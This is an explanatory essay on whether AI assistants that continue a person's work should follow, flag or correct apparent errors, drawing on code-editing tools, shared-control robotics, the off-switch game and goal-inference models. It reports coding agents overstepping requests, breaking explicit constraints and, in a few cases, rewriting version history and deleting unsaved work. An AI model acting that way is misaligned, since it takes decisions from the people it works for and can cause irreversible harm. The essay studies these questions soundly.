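# When an AI assistant that works alongside a person should stop copying them

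## Assistants that continue a person's actions, and what they can do about an error

Many AI assistants work on something a person has already begun and is often still doing. For example, a code editor offers the rest of a line while a programmer types it, a car adds its own steering to the driver's, and an agent that can operate a computer finishes a form that someone left half filled. A *shadowing assistant* is an AI system whose next action continues, mirrors or blends with what a person is doing.

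The more familiar kind of AI agent gets a task and works on it alone. Most tests of coding agents give the agent a written task and a body of code, let it work towards a solution, and then score the code with automatic tests (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Touch*). The written task stays the same whatever happens to the code. A shadowing assistant often has no written task and must infer what the person wants mainly from what they are doing. GitHub, in a 2025 post on how it trained its Copilot editing tool, lists as one difficulty that the model must infer intent from the surrounding code, without explicit prompts. The advantage of a tool that works from recent edits is that developers can carry on working, whereas chat forces them to stop and describe what they want (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025, *Next Edit Prediction*).

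A person's wrong entry is a fault in the work, and it also misleads a shadowing assistant about what the work is for. An agent with a written task can check the entry against the task, but a shadowing assistant can check it only against the person's other actions and whatever it has learned about people in general.

### How these assistants work

Code completion is the simplest case. A language model takes the code around the cursor and generates a continuation, which the editor shows as faint "ghost text" for the programmer to accept or ignore. Because the continuation can only add code, the tool cannot fix an error in the prefix (the code already in place). It can only build on the error or offer nothing.

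Next-edit suggestions, which a tool proposes from the developer's recent edits without a request, lift that restriction. GitHub Next's *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions* explains that completion works from the current version of the code, while next-edit suggestions also use the history of changes. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes the steps. The model receives recently viewed code, the current file, a record of recent edits and the cursor's line. It returns either an empty reply, meaning no edit, or one or more patches. Each patch gives a file, a line number, the lines to delete and any lines to add. The editor shows the first patch and, once the developer accepts it, can show the next one from memory.

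An assistant that can delete text can correct a person's error instead of building on it. In one of the Microsoft teams' examples, a programmer has a file about feeding fish to penguins and has typed `Fa` to start a new class name. Copilot's earlier system always consulted a completion model first, and that model extends the letters to `FastingPenguin`. The newer model replaces them with `Fish`.

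Coding agents take larger steps. An agent repeatedly reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next command. Meanwhile the user may be changing the same files. Tan and colleagues found changes by the user in 59.0% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a released set of real coding sessions. Such an agent usually has written instructions as well, so it shadows the user only in part. Unlike a completion tool, it can also have an outdated record of a file, because the record dates from the last time the agent read it. In a small demonstration from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that a shop ships orders free from a threshold of 100. Something outside the agent's view then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify. An agent in this position cannot respond to a user's error, because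 it has no sign that the user did anything.

In shared control of a vehicle, the person and the system act on the same controls at the same moment. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review such systems for computer cursors and robotic arms, and the weighted sum they give fits a steering wheel equally well:

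u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

Here u_human is the person's command, u_AI is the system's, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the system's share. Suppose a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees left while the system plans to hold it straight. With α at 0.3, the car steers 7 degrees left. With α at 1, the driver's command has no effect. A designer can fix α in advance or let it vary, for instance by raising it as an obstacle gets closer or as the system becomes more confident about the person's goal. Some systems estimate that goal by keeping a probability for each goal the person might have and updating it with every movement the person makes. Alternatives to blending include passing control wholly from one party to the other at set points, or dividing the job so that the driver steers while the car maintains the speed.

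Computer-use agents operate a machine through its screen, mouse, keyboard or command line. Typically, the agent takes an image of the screen, chooses a click or some keystrokes, and takes another image to see the result. A *takeover* is the point at which an agent starts to continue a task that someone else began. The agent has the filled-in boxes, the open windows and perhaps a short request to finish the job. It usually has no record of how the entries got there, so a figure that the person copied from a document looks the same as one they guessed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of this work, in which a personal assistant has access to someone's calendar and email. The assistant may be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and it has to work out from past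 behaviour which preferences last and which applied only to one busy week.

### Ways to respond

When a person's action looks wrong, an assistant can respond in six ways. These differ in how much control the person keeps and how much the person finds out.

| Response | What the assistant does | The person's control | The person's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Continues in line with the action, error included | Complete, but later steps now rest on the error | Learns nothing |
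| Correct silently | Replaces or undoes the action without notice | Lost for that action, unless the person spots the change | Learns nothing, and may hold a false picture of the work |
| Correct openly | Replaces the action in view, or proposes to | Can refuse or reverse the change | Learns what the assistant changed |
| Flag | Tells the person that the action looks wrong and leaves it alone | Complete | Learns of the doubt, if they notice the message |
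| Halt | Stops acting until the person answers | Decides the matter, but has no help until then | Learns of the doubt for certain |
| Override | Puts its own action in place of the person's while the person is still acting | Lost for that moment | Often notices the intervention, perhaps without the reason |

An assistant that follows a person's actions can make a *carried-forward error*, in which it repeats the person's error or builds on it. An assistant that corrects the person risks a *false correction*, in which it changes something the person did deliberately. Developers of editing models already measure one form of false correction. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) includes a test called Roll-back, which counts how often a model wrongly reverts a change that the user has just made.

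The differences between these responses depend on the interface as much as on the model. A patch that replaces `Fa` with `Fish` is an open correction if the editor displays it and waits for the Tab key, and a silent one if the editor applies it without telling the programmer. Even an open correction informs only a programmer who reads it, and someone who presses Tab several times in a row may not read it. A flag can be as slight as the small banner in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), which a coding assistant shows in the editor when it detects an occasion to step in. The developer can dismiss the banner, and sees the suggestion and its code only after opening it.

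Copilot's empty reply does not fit neatly into the table because it neither builds on the error nor reveals it. The programmer cannot tell whether the model detected something doubtful or had no edit to suggest. The Microsoft teams still think an empty reply is sometimes the best response, since even a correct edit can be unwelcome at the wrong moment.

An assistant's options also depend on how much time it has. It can wait an hour for an answer when helping with a form, but not even two seconds in a car at speed, so assistants override people mostly in vehicles and other machines. Even so, Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems which often override people without clear justification frustrate them and reduce their trust.

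### Slips, mistakes and deliberate choices

The right response depends on what kind of act the person has performed, and most of the terms for describing these acts come from the psychology of error. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that was not what the person intended, and examined about a thousand incidents. In one, someone puts the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. In another, someone stops the car and unbuckles a watchband instead of the seatbelt. Norman called these description errors because the intention is sound but underspecified, so the person performs the right act on a similar but wrong object. He set aside errors in choosing the goal or making the plan, because they are not slips.

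Those other errors are *mistakes*, in which a person does what they intended but acts on a false belief or a bad plan. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, distinguishes slips from mistakes with examples from medicine. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has slipped. If the physician instead writes the dose they intended, but used the wrong formula to adjust it for a patient with kidney trouble, they have made a mistake.

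Reason's third category is the violation, a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* he stresses that most violations are not malicious. British railway rules forbade shunters to stand between wagons being pushed together, but some couplings were too short to fasten at any other moment, so the men stood there, and some died each year. Other violations turn out to be right. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure was for everyone to go to the accommodation area, and most of those who obeyed were killed. Some divers ignored the procedure, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat.

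The divers' act is one of many deliberate choices that only look wrong, a group that matters a great deal for assistants. Many of these choices break no rule. They look odd because the person knows something about the situation that an onlooker does not. For an assistant, a knowing violation and an odd-looking but sound decision are both *deliberate choices*, because the person means the action and would stand by it if asked. A violation may still endanger other people.

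Asking "Did you mean to do that?" catches slips, because a person who has slipped will usually say no as soon as they look. It does not distinguish a mistake from an action taken for a good reason, because the person will say yes in both cases. A mistaken person will keep saying yes until they learn the fact they had wrong. The HSE, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, also cautions that some errors are hard to place in a single category, and that people often misidentify mistakes due to poor training as violations.

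An onlooker sees only the action, and the same action can come from any of these sources. The programmer who typed `Fa` may have hit the wrong key while typing `Fish`. They may want a class for penguins that skip meals because they mistakenly believe nothing in the file records hunger, though the existing class has a field for it. They may know about the field but break the team's rule against duplicate code to get a demonstration working. Or the program may need a class for fasting penguins.

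The same goes for a user who lowers the free-shipping threshold from 100 to 50 while a coding agent is working on the shop. The user may have meant to change the number on the next line. They may have misread a memo about a different country, or they may be skipping a required review to try something out. The shop may also have a new policy. Similarly, a driver who accelerates towards an amber light may have hit the wrong pedal, may think the light is still green, or may know it is amber and be in a hurry. Or the driver may have seen in the mirror that the lorry behind is too close to stop.

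### The pay-box example

In a simple case, a person is filling in a form with one box for gross pay (before tax and other deductions) and another for net pay (after them). They type their gross pay in the net pay box. The assistant helping them can tell that the figure is gross pay, for example from an employment contract open in another window.

If the person has deductions, the entry is a slip. It is a typical example of what Norman calls a description error, because the person put the right figure in a neighbouring box that looks the same. If the person has no deductions, gross and net pay are equal and the entry is correct. The person might also misunderstand the word "net", or overstate their income on purpose to get a loan, but the first two possibilities are enough to make the problem hard. They look identical on the screen, and the form does not show whether the person has deductions.

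An assistant that follows will leave the figure and use it to fill in the boxes below, such as net pay for the year. If the entry was a slip, this also makes it harder to find. According to Norman, people catch their slips when something reveals a gap between what they intended and what they did. One person who had poured orange juice into a coffee mug noticed only when she wanted coffee. If the later boxes all agree with the wrong figure, the form doesn't reveal such a gap. An assistant that corrects will subtract an estimate of the usual deductions, which replaces a correct number with a wrong one if the person has none. An assistant could instead flag the entry with a note beside the box, or stop filling in the form until the person replies. The best choice depends on how likely a slip is, how much harm each kind of error would do, and how disruptive each interruption would be.

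People hold four views on what the assistant should do: follow the person, act on what the person meant, stop and tell the person, or override the person only at fixed safety limits. Supporters of these views disagree about who should make the final decision and how much harm an unneeded interruption does. They also disagree about facts: whether an assistant can tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, how often present systems carry errors forward, and whether those systems do better when they depart from the person's actions.

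## The case for following the person

The simplest policy for an assistant that works alongside a person is to follow them. If a programmer gives a variable a clumsy name, the assistant uses that name in the lines below. Supporters accept that some errors will get through, but they think the alternative is worse.

The first argument for following the person is that the person is responsible for the work. When an applicant signs a loan form, the lender holds them to the figures in it. When a program breaks, colleagues ask the developer to explain why. If the assistant has changed the work without telling the person, the person has to answer for a decision they never made.

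The person also knows things that the assistant can't see, such as a new policy that lowered the free-shipping threshold. An assistant that treats anything it can't explain as a mistake will interfere most with people who know their situation best.

An assistant that follows the person is also easier to supervise. A programmer whose tool only continues what is there mainly has to check their own line, but if the tool sometimes improves on their work, they have to check everywhere, including the places where they were already right.

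Finally, consistency is valuable in itself. A program that uses one clumsy naming scheme throughout is easier to search than one that uses two. A table that lists every price before tax becomes unusable if an assistant "corrects" half of them. A person who dislikes a convention can change it everywhere at once, whereas an assistant often sees only part of the work.

### The off-switch game

The best-known formal argument for leaving decisions with a person comes from research on whether a machine would let someone switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take one action, which is worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to get the best result for the human, so the two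 have no conflict of interest, but they have different information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the assumption that the human knows the action's value and the robot does not.

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

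Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. If the action could turn out either good or bad, both terms are above zero, so the robot does best to wait.

Suppose that, in the pay-box example, replacing the figure is worth 10 if the entry was a slip and −20 if it was correct, and that the assistant puts the chance of a slip at 80%. These numbers are invented. Replacing the figure without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Proposing the change to someone who always answers correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because that person refuses the bad corrections.

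People do not always answer correctly, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). This person errs more often when less is at stake, and a larger β means more errors overall. With β at 10, the person in the example accepts a good correction 73% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time, and proposing the correction is worth about 5.4. With β at 20, the person accepts a good correction 62% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time. The value of proposing falls to 3.9, so the assistant does slightly better by changing the figure without asking. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

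For a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human tends to choose what is good for them. But a designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, more uncertainty than the evidence warranted made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

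The game supports following less directly than it appears to. The robot defers by making a proposal and waiting for an answer, much as a text editor shows a suggestion and waits for the Tab key. A shadowing assistant follows the person without asking. The theorem applies to following only if we treat the person's entry as a decision they made knowing its value, which is reasonable for a deliberate choice but not for a slip.

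### Obedience and inferred preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a situation closer to shadowing, because the person acts first. In each round, a human orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Both want the same outcome. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The human sometimes gives a poor order, but better orders are more likely than worse ones. The main analysis also assumes that no round affects the next.

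An obedient robot carries out every order. Another kind of robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and picks the action that scores best under that estimate. If it has the right model of the human and uses the average of its updated beliefs about the weights, its expected reward is never lower than the obedient robot's, and the two are equal only if the human never errs. It can do better because a series of orders gives more evidence of what someone wants than one order does, so the robot can recognise an order that doesn't fit. Its eventual advantage is largest with the most error-prone people, although it learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier evidence.

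This result counts against following, but it can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient robot.

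A coding assistant might have a model of a developer's preferences that includes speed and brevity but not compatibility with one client's old system. Whenever the developer kept a verbose function for that client, the assistant would treat it as carelessness and shorten it. More examples would not fix this, because no weighting of speed and brevity explains the developer's choice.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for the problem. The robot obeys for an initial period, which is ten orders in their simulation. After each order, it estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under that estimate. It nearly always should be. If it often isn't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They advise aiming for robots that judge when to obey, but say to "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

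The mathematics covers simple weighted sums and simulated people. Today's language models consider far more than ten features, which should help according to this analysis. But they still lack facts about the particular person's circumstances, and a missing fact can make a sound action look like an error, just as a missing preference can.

### When assistants do more than the person asked

The largest body of evidence on unwelcome departures from what people asked for comes from coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to or corrected what the agent had done, and a second pass removed any that the logs did not support, leaving 16,118. Two human annotators checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

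In 10.20% of the episodes, the agent went beyond the request. Agents repeatedly took a question as permission to change the code, or a narrow task as permission for broader work, such as adding infrastructure that nobody had requested. In one session, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent assumed that landscape was the fault and switched the document to 4:3, but the developer replied that the whole presentation should be in 16:9 landscape.

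In a larger group, 38.33% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint. For example, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. During the study, objections per message fell. The share of objections about overreach also fell, while the share about broken constraints grew.

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was to effort and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent did something it had no authority to do, such as rewriting a project's version history and deleting unsaved work. These figures have an important bias because they come from episodes in which a developer complained. They leave out any departure that the developer silently welcomed, including those that caught a developer's error. The study therefore shows the harm from unwelcome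 initiative but can't show that agents would do better with no initiative at all.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour at Meta without relying on complaints in each session. They first studied runs that users had marked with a "dislike", then used language models to search 42,920 runs of the company's coding agent for the same faults. They found unrequested changes, such as edits to unrelated files and changes the user had to revert, in 6.62% of runs. They found failures to follow instructions, a separate category that also covers some excessive editing, in 15.95%. These are shares of all runs, so they are not comparable with the larger study's 10.20%, which is a share of complaints.

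A better model made unrequested changes less common but did not eliminate them, with a rate of 6.55% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. The Wink system monitors the agent and inserts reminders when it goes off course. When Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of successful recoveries by hand, 17% came after a reminder not to overdo the task, so a plain instruction can correct at least some overreach.

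People also correct AI assistants very often. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found that users of the coding agent Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% with interruptions included. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

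That 46% includes reports of bugs and users who changed their minds, so it is not a rate of overreach. It also isn't wholly independent evidence, since an earlier release of SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. It is more useful as a sign of how particular people are about their work. The most common type of user in the data was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects how the agent pursues it. Someone like that has little use for an assistant that substitutes its own way of doing things.

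### Giving up performance to keep control

Some people will accept a worse result in return for more control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, operated a robotic arm with a joystick. The system combined each person's commands with its own using the weighted sum described earlier, and its commands got more weight as its confidence about which object the person was reaching for increased.

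The participants first tried the arm without help and at three preset levels of assistance, then asked for adjustments, such as "more" or "little less", until they were satisfied. Each person did this for two tasks, reaching to grasp an object and reaching to scoop from a bowl, for a total of 34 rounds. In 7 rounds, the person chose a setting that was slower than maximum assistance, and in 14, one that required more switching between the joystick's control modes. They had already tried the maximum, so they knew a setting with better results was available.

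The uninjured participants reduced the assistance again before their second task, although their performance got worse. The participants with spinal cord injuries increased it. This complicates the argument, because the people who most needed the arm wanted more help from it. Four people are too few to settle the question, and the 7 slower rounds are also weak evidence. Participants started from the middle setting when they adjusted the assistance for the first task, so some may have stopped before they reached the level they preferred.

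Other research on assistive robots points to the same trade-off. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes earlier findings that more automation improves success and efficiency but weakens people's sense that they are the ones acting. However, controlling everything manually can be very slow. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user of a robotic arm who could take 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth.

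A recent experiment suggests that people value an AI model's help, and that many may prefer help that never alters their commands. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined human control of a robotic arm with a pretrained AI model. Thirteen able-bodied people tried four methods on a real arm. None of them ranked unaided control first, and they completed only 34.5% of the tasks that way. The favourite, with six first-place votes, let the model run the arm until the person touched the controls, then gave the person full command. Its success rate was 77.4%. The other seven first-place votes went to methods that blended the person's commands with the model's.

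### A slip is not a decision

The arguments for following assume that a person's action expresses what the person decided, which isn't true of a slip. If someone enters gross pay in the net pay box by mistake, an assistant that carries the figure forward is copying something the person didn't intend. Milli and colleagues give a similar pair of cases. A self-driving car should defer to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

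Several of the arguments become reasons not to copy the person when the action is a slip. The applicant will have to answer for the wrong figure, so they have a reason to want to hear about it. Their private knowledge doesn't make the entry right, because they didn't use it when they typed in the wrong box. And if one entry in a column of fifty breaks the pattern, consistency is a reason to doubt that entry rather than copy it. Mistakes are harder because the person did decide and may resent interference, even though they know less than they think about the point that matters.

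A defender of following can reply that the assistant can't tell these cases apart, which is a good argument against silent correction. With the payoffs used earlier, replacing the pay figure gains 10 if the entry was a slip and loses 20 if it was correct, so the assistant should replace it only if it thinks the chance of a slip is above two in three. If the assistant's estimates are poor, never changing the person's work may give better results than acting on those estimates.

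The reply is much weaker as an argument against telling the person, because a note beside the box also leaves the decision with them. In the off-switch game, the robot would always ask a person who answers correctly, but the game has no penalty for asking. In practice, asking takes the person's attention, and a completion tool that asked about every unusual keystroke would be unusable. The case for following is strongest with that kind of tool, because the steps are small, the programmer is looking at the line, and one keystroke undoes a suggestion. The case is much weaker when an agent takes over a half-finished form and is about to build fifty entries on one doubtful figure while the person is away from the screen.

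## The case for acting on what the person meant

Most actions are a means to something else. An applicant types a figure in the net pay box so that the lender will know their net pay. A rival view to following is that an assistant should treat each action as evidence of the person's goal and serve that goal, even if it has to change the action. A taxi driver does this by heading for the station when a passenger going there says "left" while pointing right.

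Supporters agree that the person should decide what the work is for. But people don't decide to make mistakes, so supporters want the assistant to follow the person's goal instead of copying the mistake.

The argument is especially strong when people have no way to express exactly what they want. A joystick has fewer directions of movement than a robotic arm, so someone using a joystick to make the arm reach for a bottle can only approximate the movement they have in mind. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes assistance as doing what the user wants, which may differ from what the user commands.

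### Inferring a goal from actions

The assistant starts with a set of goals the person might have and a probability for each. For a robotic arm at a table, the goals might be to grasp the cup or to grasp the block. The assistant also needs a model of how someone with each goal would act. The usual choice is the *noisy-rational* model, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes err:

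P(a | g) = exp(V(a, g) / β) / Σ exp(V(a′, g) / β)

Here a is the action, g is the goal, V(a, g) is how well the action serves the goal, and the sum covers every action a′ the person could have taken. A person with β close to zero almost always picks the best action, and one with a very large β picks almost at random. The fallible human in the off-switch game follows the same formula but has only two actions to choose from.

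Bayes' rule then turns the model around, from how likely the action is under each goal to how likely each goal is given the action:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) · P(g′)

Suppose the cup is on the left and the block is on the right. A push towards the object the person wants is worth 2 more than a push away from it, and β is 1. Someone who wants the cup then pushes left 88% of the time, and someone who wants the block pushes left 12% of the time. If the two goals start out equally likely, one push left raises the probability that the person wants the cup to 88%, and three raise it to 99.8%. If the person then pushes right once, the probability falls only to 98%, so the assistant treats that push as probably a slip and keeps helping towards the cup. Two more pushes to the right would make the goals equally likely again.

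Without the allowance for error, the first push left would rule out the block and the push right would rule out the cup, leaving no possible goal.

Robots usually apply the same idea to a whole path. Dragan and Srinivasa's method takes the person's path so far, adds the best way to reach a given object from there, and compares the total with the best path to that object from the start. If the path so far would be a long detour for someone who wants the cup, the person probably doesn't want the cup. When Dragan and Srinivasa ran this method on the recorded movements of eight people, it identified the right object more of the time than a method that picked the nearest object. The people always wanted the farther object, which put the nearest-object method at a disadvantage, but the path method still did better after an adjustment for that.

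Acting on what a person meant depends on having a good model of that person. Some of the eight people moved the arm one joint at a time, which a model based on short paths does not predict. False beliefs cause similar trouble because they make people choose the wrong action consistently, so an assistant may not be able to tell mistakes from preferences.

### The pay-box calculation

The same reasoning applies to the pay-box example, where a person has typed their gross pay in the net pay box. Suppose 1% of people have no deductions, so gross pay is the correct entry for them, and 3% of the rest type gross pay by mistake. These figures, and the costs below, are invented for illustration.

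Out of all applicants, 0.99 × 0.03 = 2.97% enter gross pay by error and 1% enter it correctly. The chance that a given entry of this kind is an error is therefore

0.0297 / (0.0297 + 0.01) = 0.0297 / 0.0397 ≈ 75%

The error is uncommon, but people with no deductions are rarer still, so most entries that look wrong are wrong.

Now suppose that following an error does 100 units of harm, for example because the lender rejects the application, and that a false correction does 150. If p is the chance of an error, the expected harm is 100p from following the entry and 150(1 − p) from correcting it. Correcting does less expected harm once p exceeds 150 / (100 + 150), or 60%. At 75%, the expected harm is 75 from following and about 38 from correcting, so the assistant should correct the entry.

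The answer changes with small changes in the facts:

| People with no deductions | Others who type gross pay by error | Chance that the entry is an error | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 75% | Correct |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | Follow |
| 2% | 3% | 60% (just under) | Follow, by a hair |
| 20% | 3% | 11% | Follow |

The last row might describe applicants who ticked "self-employed" earlier in the form. An assistant that ignored the tick would introduce errors into hundreds of accurate forms for every few dozen errors it fixed.

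The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows the right figure. If it can only estimate the deductions, a correction may replace one wrong number with another. If correcting a real error still left an average cost of 40, the threshold would rise from 60% to about 71%, and the 75% case would still narrowly pass. The comparison also leaves out asking the person, which would often be better than either correcting or copying.

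### Blending commands by confidence

Engineers built assistance of this kind long before language models. Dragan and Srinivasa trace it to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Many later systems either assumed the robot already knew the person's goal or had the robot choose among a few preset paths.

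Dragan and Srinivasa showed that these varied methods all amount to a weighted sum of the person's command and the robot's, the formula given earlier for shared control. They proposed that the robot's weight should depend on how good its prediction is. One simple measure of confidence rises as the arm gets closer to the object that the robot thinks the person wants. If the robot's weight equals its confidence c, then

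u_final = (1 − c) · u_human + c · u_AI, where c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. Suppose D is 40 cm and the robot predicts that the person wants the cup. The person pushes the arm right at 4 cm per second, while the robot's plan would move it left, towards the cup, at the same speed. At 30 cm from the cup, the confidence c is 0.25 and the arm moves right at 2 cm per second. At 10 cm, c is 0.75 and the arm moves left at 2 cm per second, against the person's command. This helps a person who wants the cup and has pushed the wrong way, but it obstructs one who has changed their mind.

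A designer can limit the risk by capping the weight given to the robot's input, so that the person always keeps some control. Dragan and Srinivasa call this timid assistance. In aggressive assistance, the robot takes full control once its confidence passes a threshold.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident gives no help when the person needs to choose among several objects close together. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, have the robot weigh every goal at once instead. For each possible action, it calculates

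Q(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(a)

where Q_g(a) is the total cost to expect if the person's goal is g and the robot takes action a now. It then chooses the action with the lowest Q. If three objects stand in a row at the far side of the table, moving forward helps with all of them, so the robot moves forward even when it has no idea which one the person wants. A form-filling assistant could do likewise by completing the employer's name and address, which don't depend on the doubtful pay figure.

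An exact solution to this kind of problem, in which the robot also plans for what it will learn later, is usually too hard to compute. Javdani and colleagues approximate it by having the robot plan as if it will learn the person's goal at the next step, so it never does anything just to find out what the person wants. They see this as an advantage, since a robot that keeps testing people for information would probably annoy them.

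Javdani and colleagues also count only the person's inputs as evidence of what the person wants. When a robot moves the arm towards the cup, the arm's path looks more and more like that of someone who wants the cup. If the robot counted its own movement as evidence, it would become surer of whatever it guessed first. An assistant can make the same mistake on paper. If it works out annual net pay from the doubtful figure, it should not treat the match between the two boxes as a sign that the figure is right.

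### Changing the action as little as possible

Other systems don't list the possible goals at all. They learn which actions tend to work and depart from the person's action only as far as necessary. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an assistant, or copilot, to estimate the value of every action from the situation and the person's input. The copilot discards any action that fails the test

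Q′(a) ≥ (1 − t) · Q′(a*)

and takes whichever remaining action is most similar to the person's. Here Q′ is an action's value above that of the worst action, a* is the best action, and t, from 0 to 1, is the copilot's tolerance for poor choices. Suppose the best action scores 100 and t is 0.6, so the cut-off is 40. If the person picks an action that scores 70, the copilot leaves it alone, although a better one exists. If they pick one that scores 20, the copilot replaces it with the nearest acceptable action.

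Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The player could see the flags but the copilot could not, so it had to infer the landing site from the player's key presses. One simulated player flew well but acted at random 30% of the time, like someone who often hits the wrong key. With the copilot, its success rate rose from 15% to 24% and its crash rate fell from 70% to 16%. All twelve human players also landed more often and crashed less with the copilot. With its help, they reached the site more often than the copilot did alone, but also crashed more often. Some found it inconsistent and thought it steadied the craft too much, which slowed their descent.

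The copilot's usefulness depended on which player it had trained with. One simulated player steered sideways towards the landing site but never fired the main engine. A copilot that had trained with this player helped it land 46 times in 100. The player never landed with a copilot that had trained with a different player, whose only fault was slow reactions.

*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents an assistant that needs only recordings of the task done well, not rewards or a model of the user. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI model that generates images by removing noise step by step. The assistant adds some random noise to the person's action, then uses the model to remove it. Because the model has learned from good performances, the resulting action resembles what a skilled operator might do in that situation.

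The more noise is added, the less of the person's action survives. A little noise keeps the result close to what the person did, while the maximum leaves it with no connection to the person's action, so it might head for any goal in the recordings. Yoneda and colleagues give a formula for how far, with high probability, the action can move at a given amount of noise, so a designer can cap the changes in advance. The cap does not affect their direction, which is always towards what the recorded operators usually did, so the method changes an unusual but deliberate action in the same way as a clumsy one.

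### Recent systems

A fixed list of goals was long the main weakness of goal inference, because the robot can't help with a goal that isn't on it. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the list and keep revising it. Once the person has opened the oven, the model might add "put food in the oven". The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal based on the person's movements. If the movements fit none of the goals, the robot hands back full control, which is a sensible response to the problem of incomplete models that Milli and colleagues identified. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with other recent systems, though they still had to step in to fix small errors in the robot's movements.

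Another approach starts from a pretrained robot model, which can already carry out many tasks but often fails in unfamiliar settings. In a test of *Assistron* (2026), people had to rearrange objects to match a layout the robot did not know. They gave commands by joystick or voice 56.5% of the time, and the robot worked on its own the rest of the time.

Zhou and colleagues, whose tests on a real arm appear above, also tried a rule that sets the robot's weight by how well the two commands agree:

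α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 · cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the model would take. When the two directions match, the model gets 99.8% of the control. At a right angle, the person and the model share control equally, and when the directions are opposed, the model gets 0.2%. In simulation, 14 people succeeded 75.0% of the time with this rule. A fixed equal blend gave a success rate of 44.0%, no better than unaided control. One task required people to keep pushing against the model, and an equal blend cancels most of that push.

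The agreement rule works well when the person is right and the model is wrong. But under this rule, the assistant also yields when the person pushes in the wrong direction by mistake, which is when a correction would help most. The rule improves how people carry out a movement but mostly leaves them to decide where to go.

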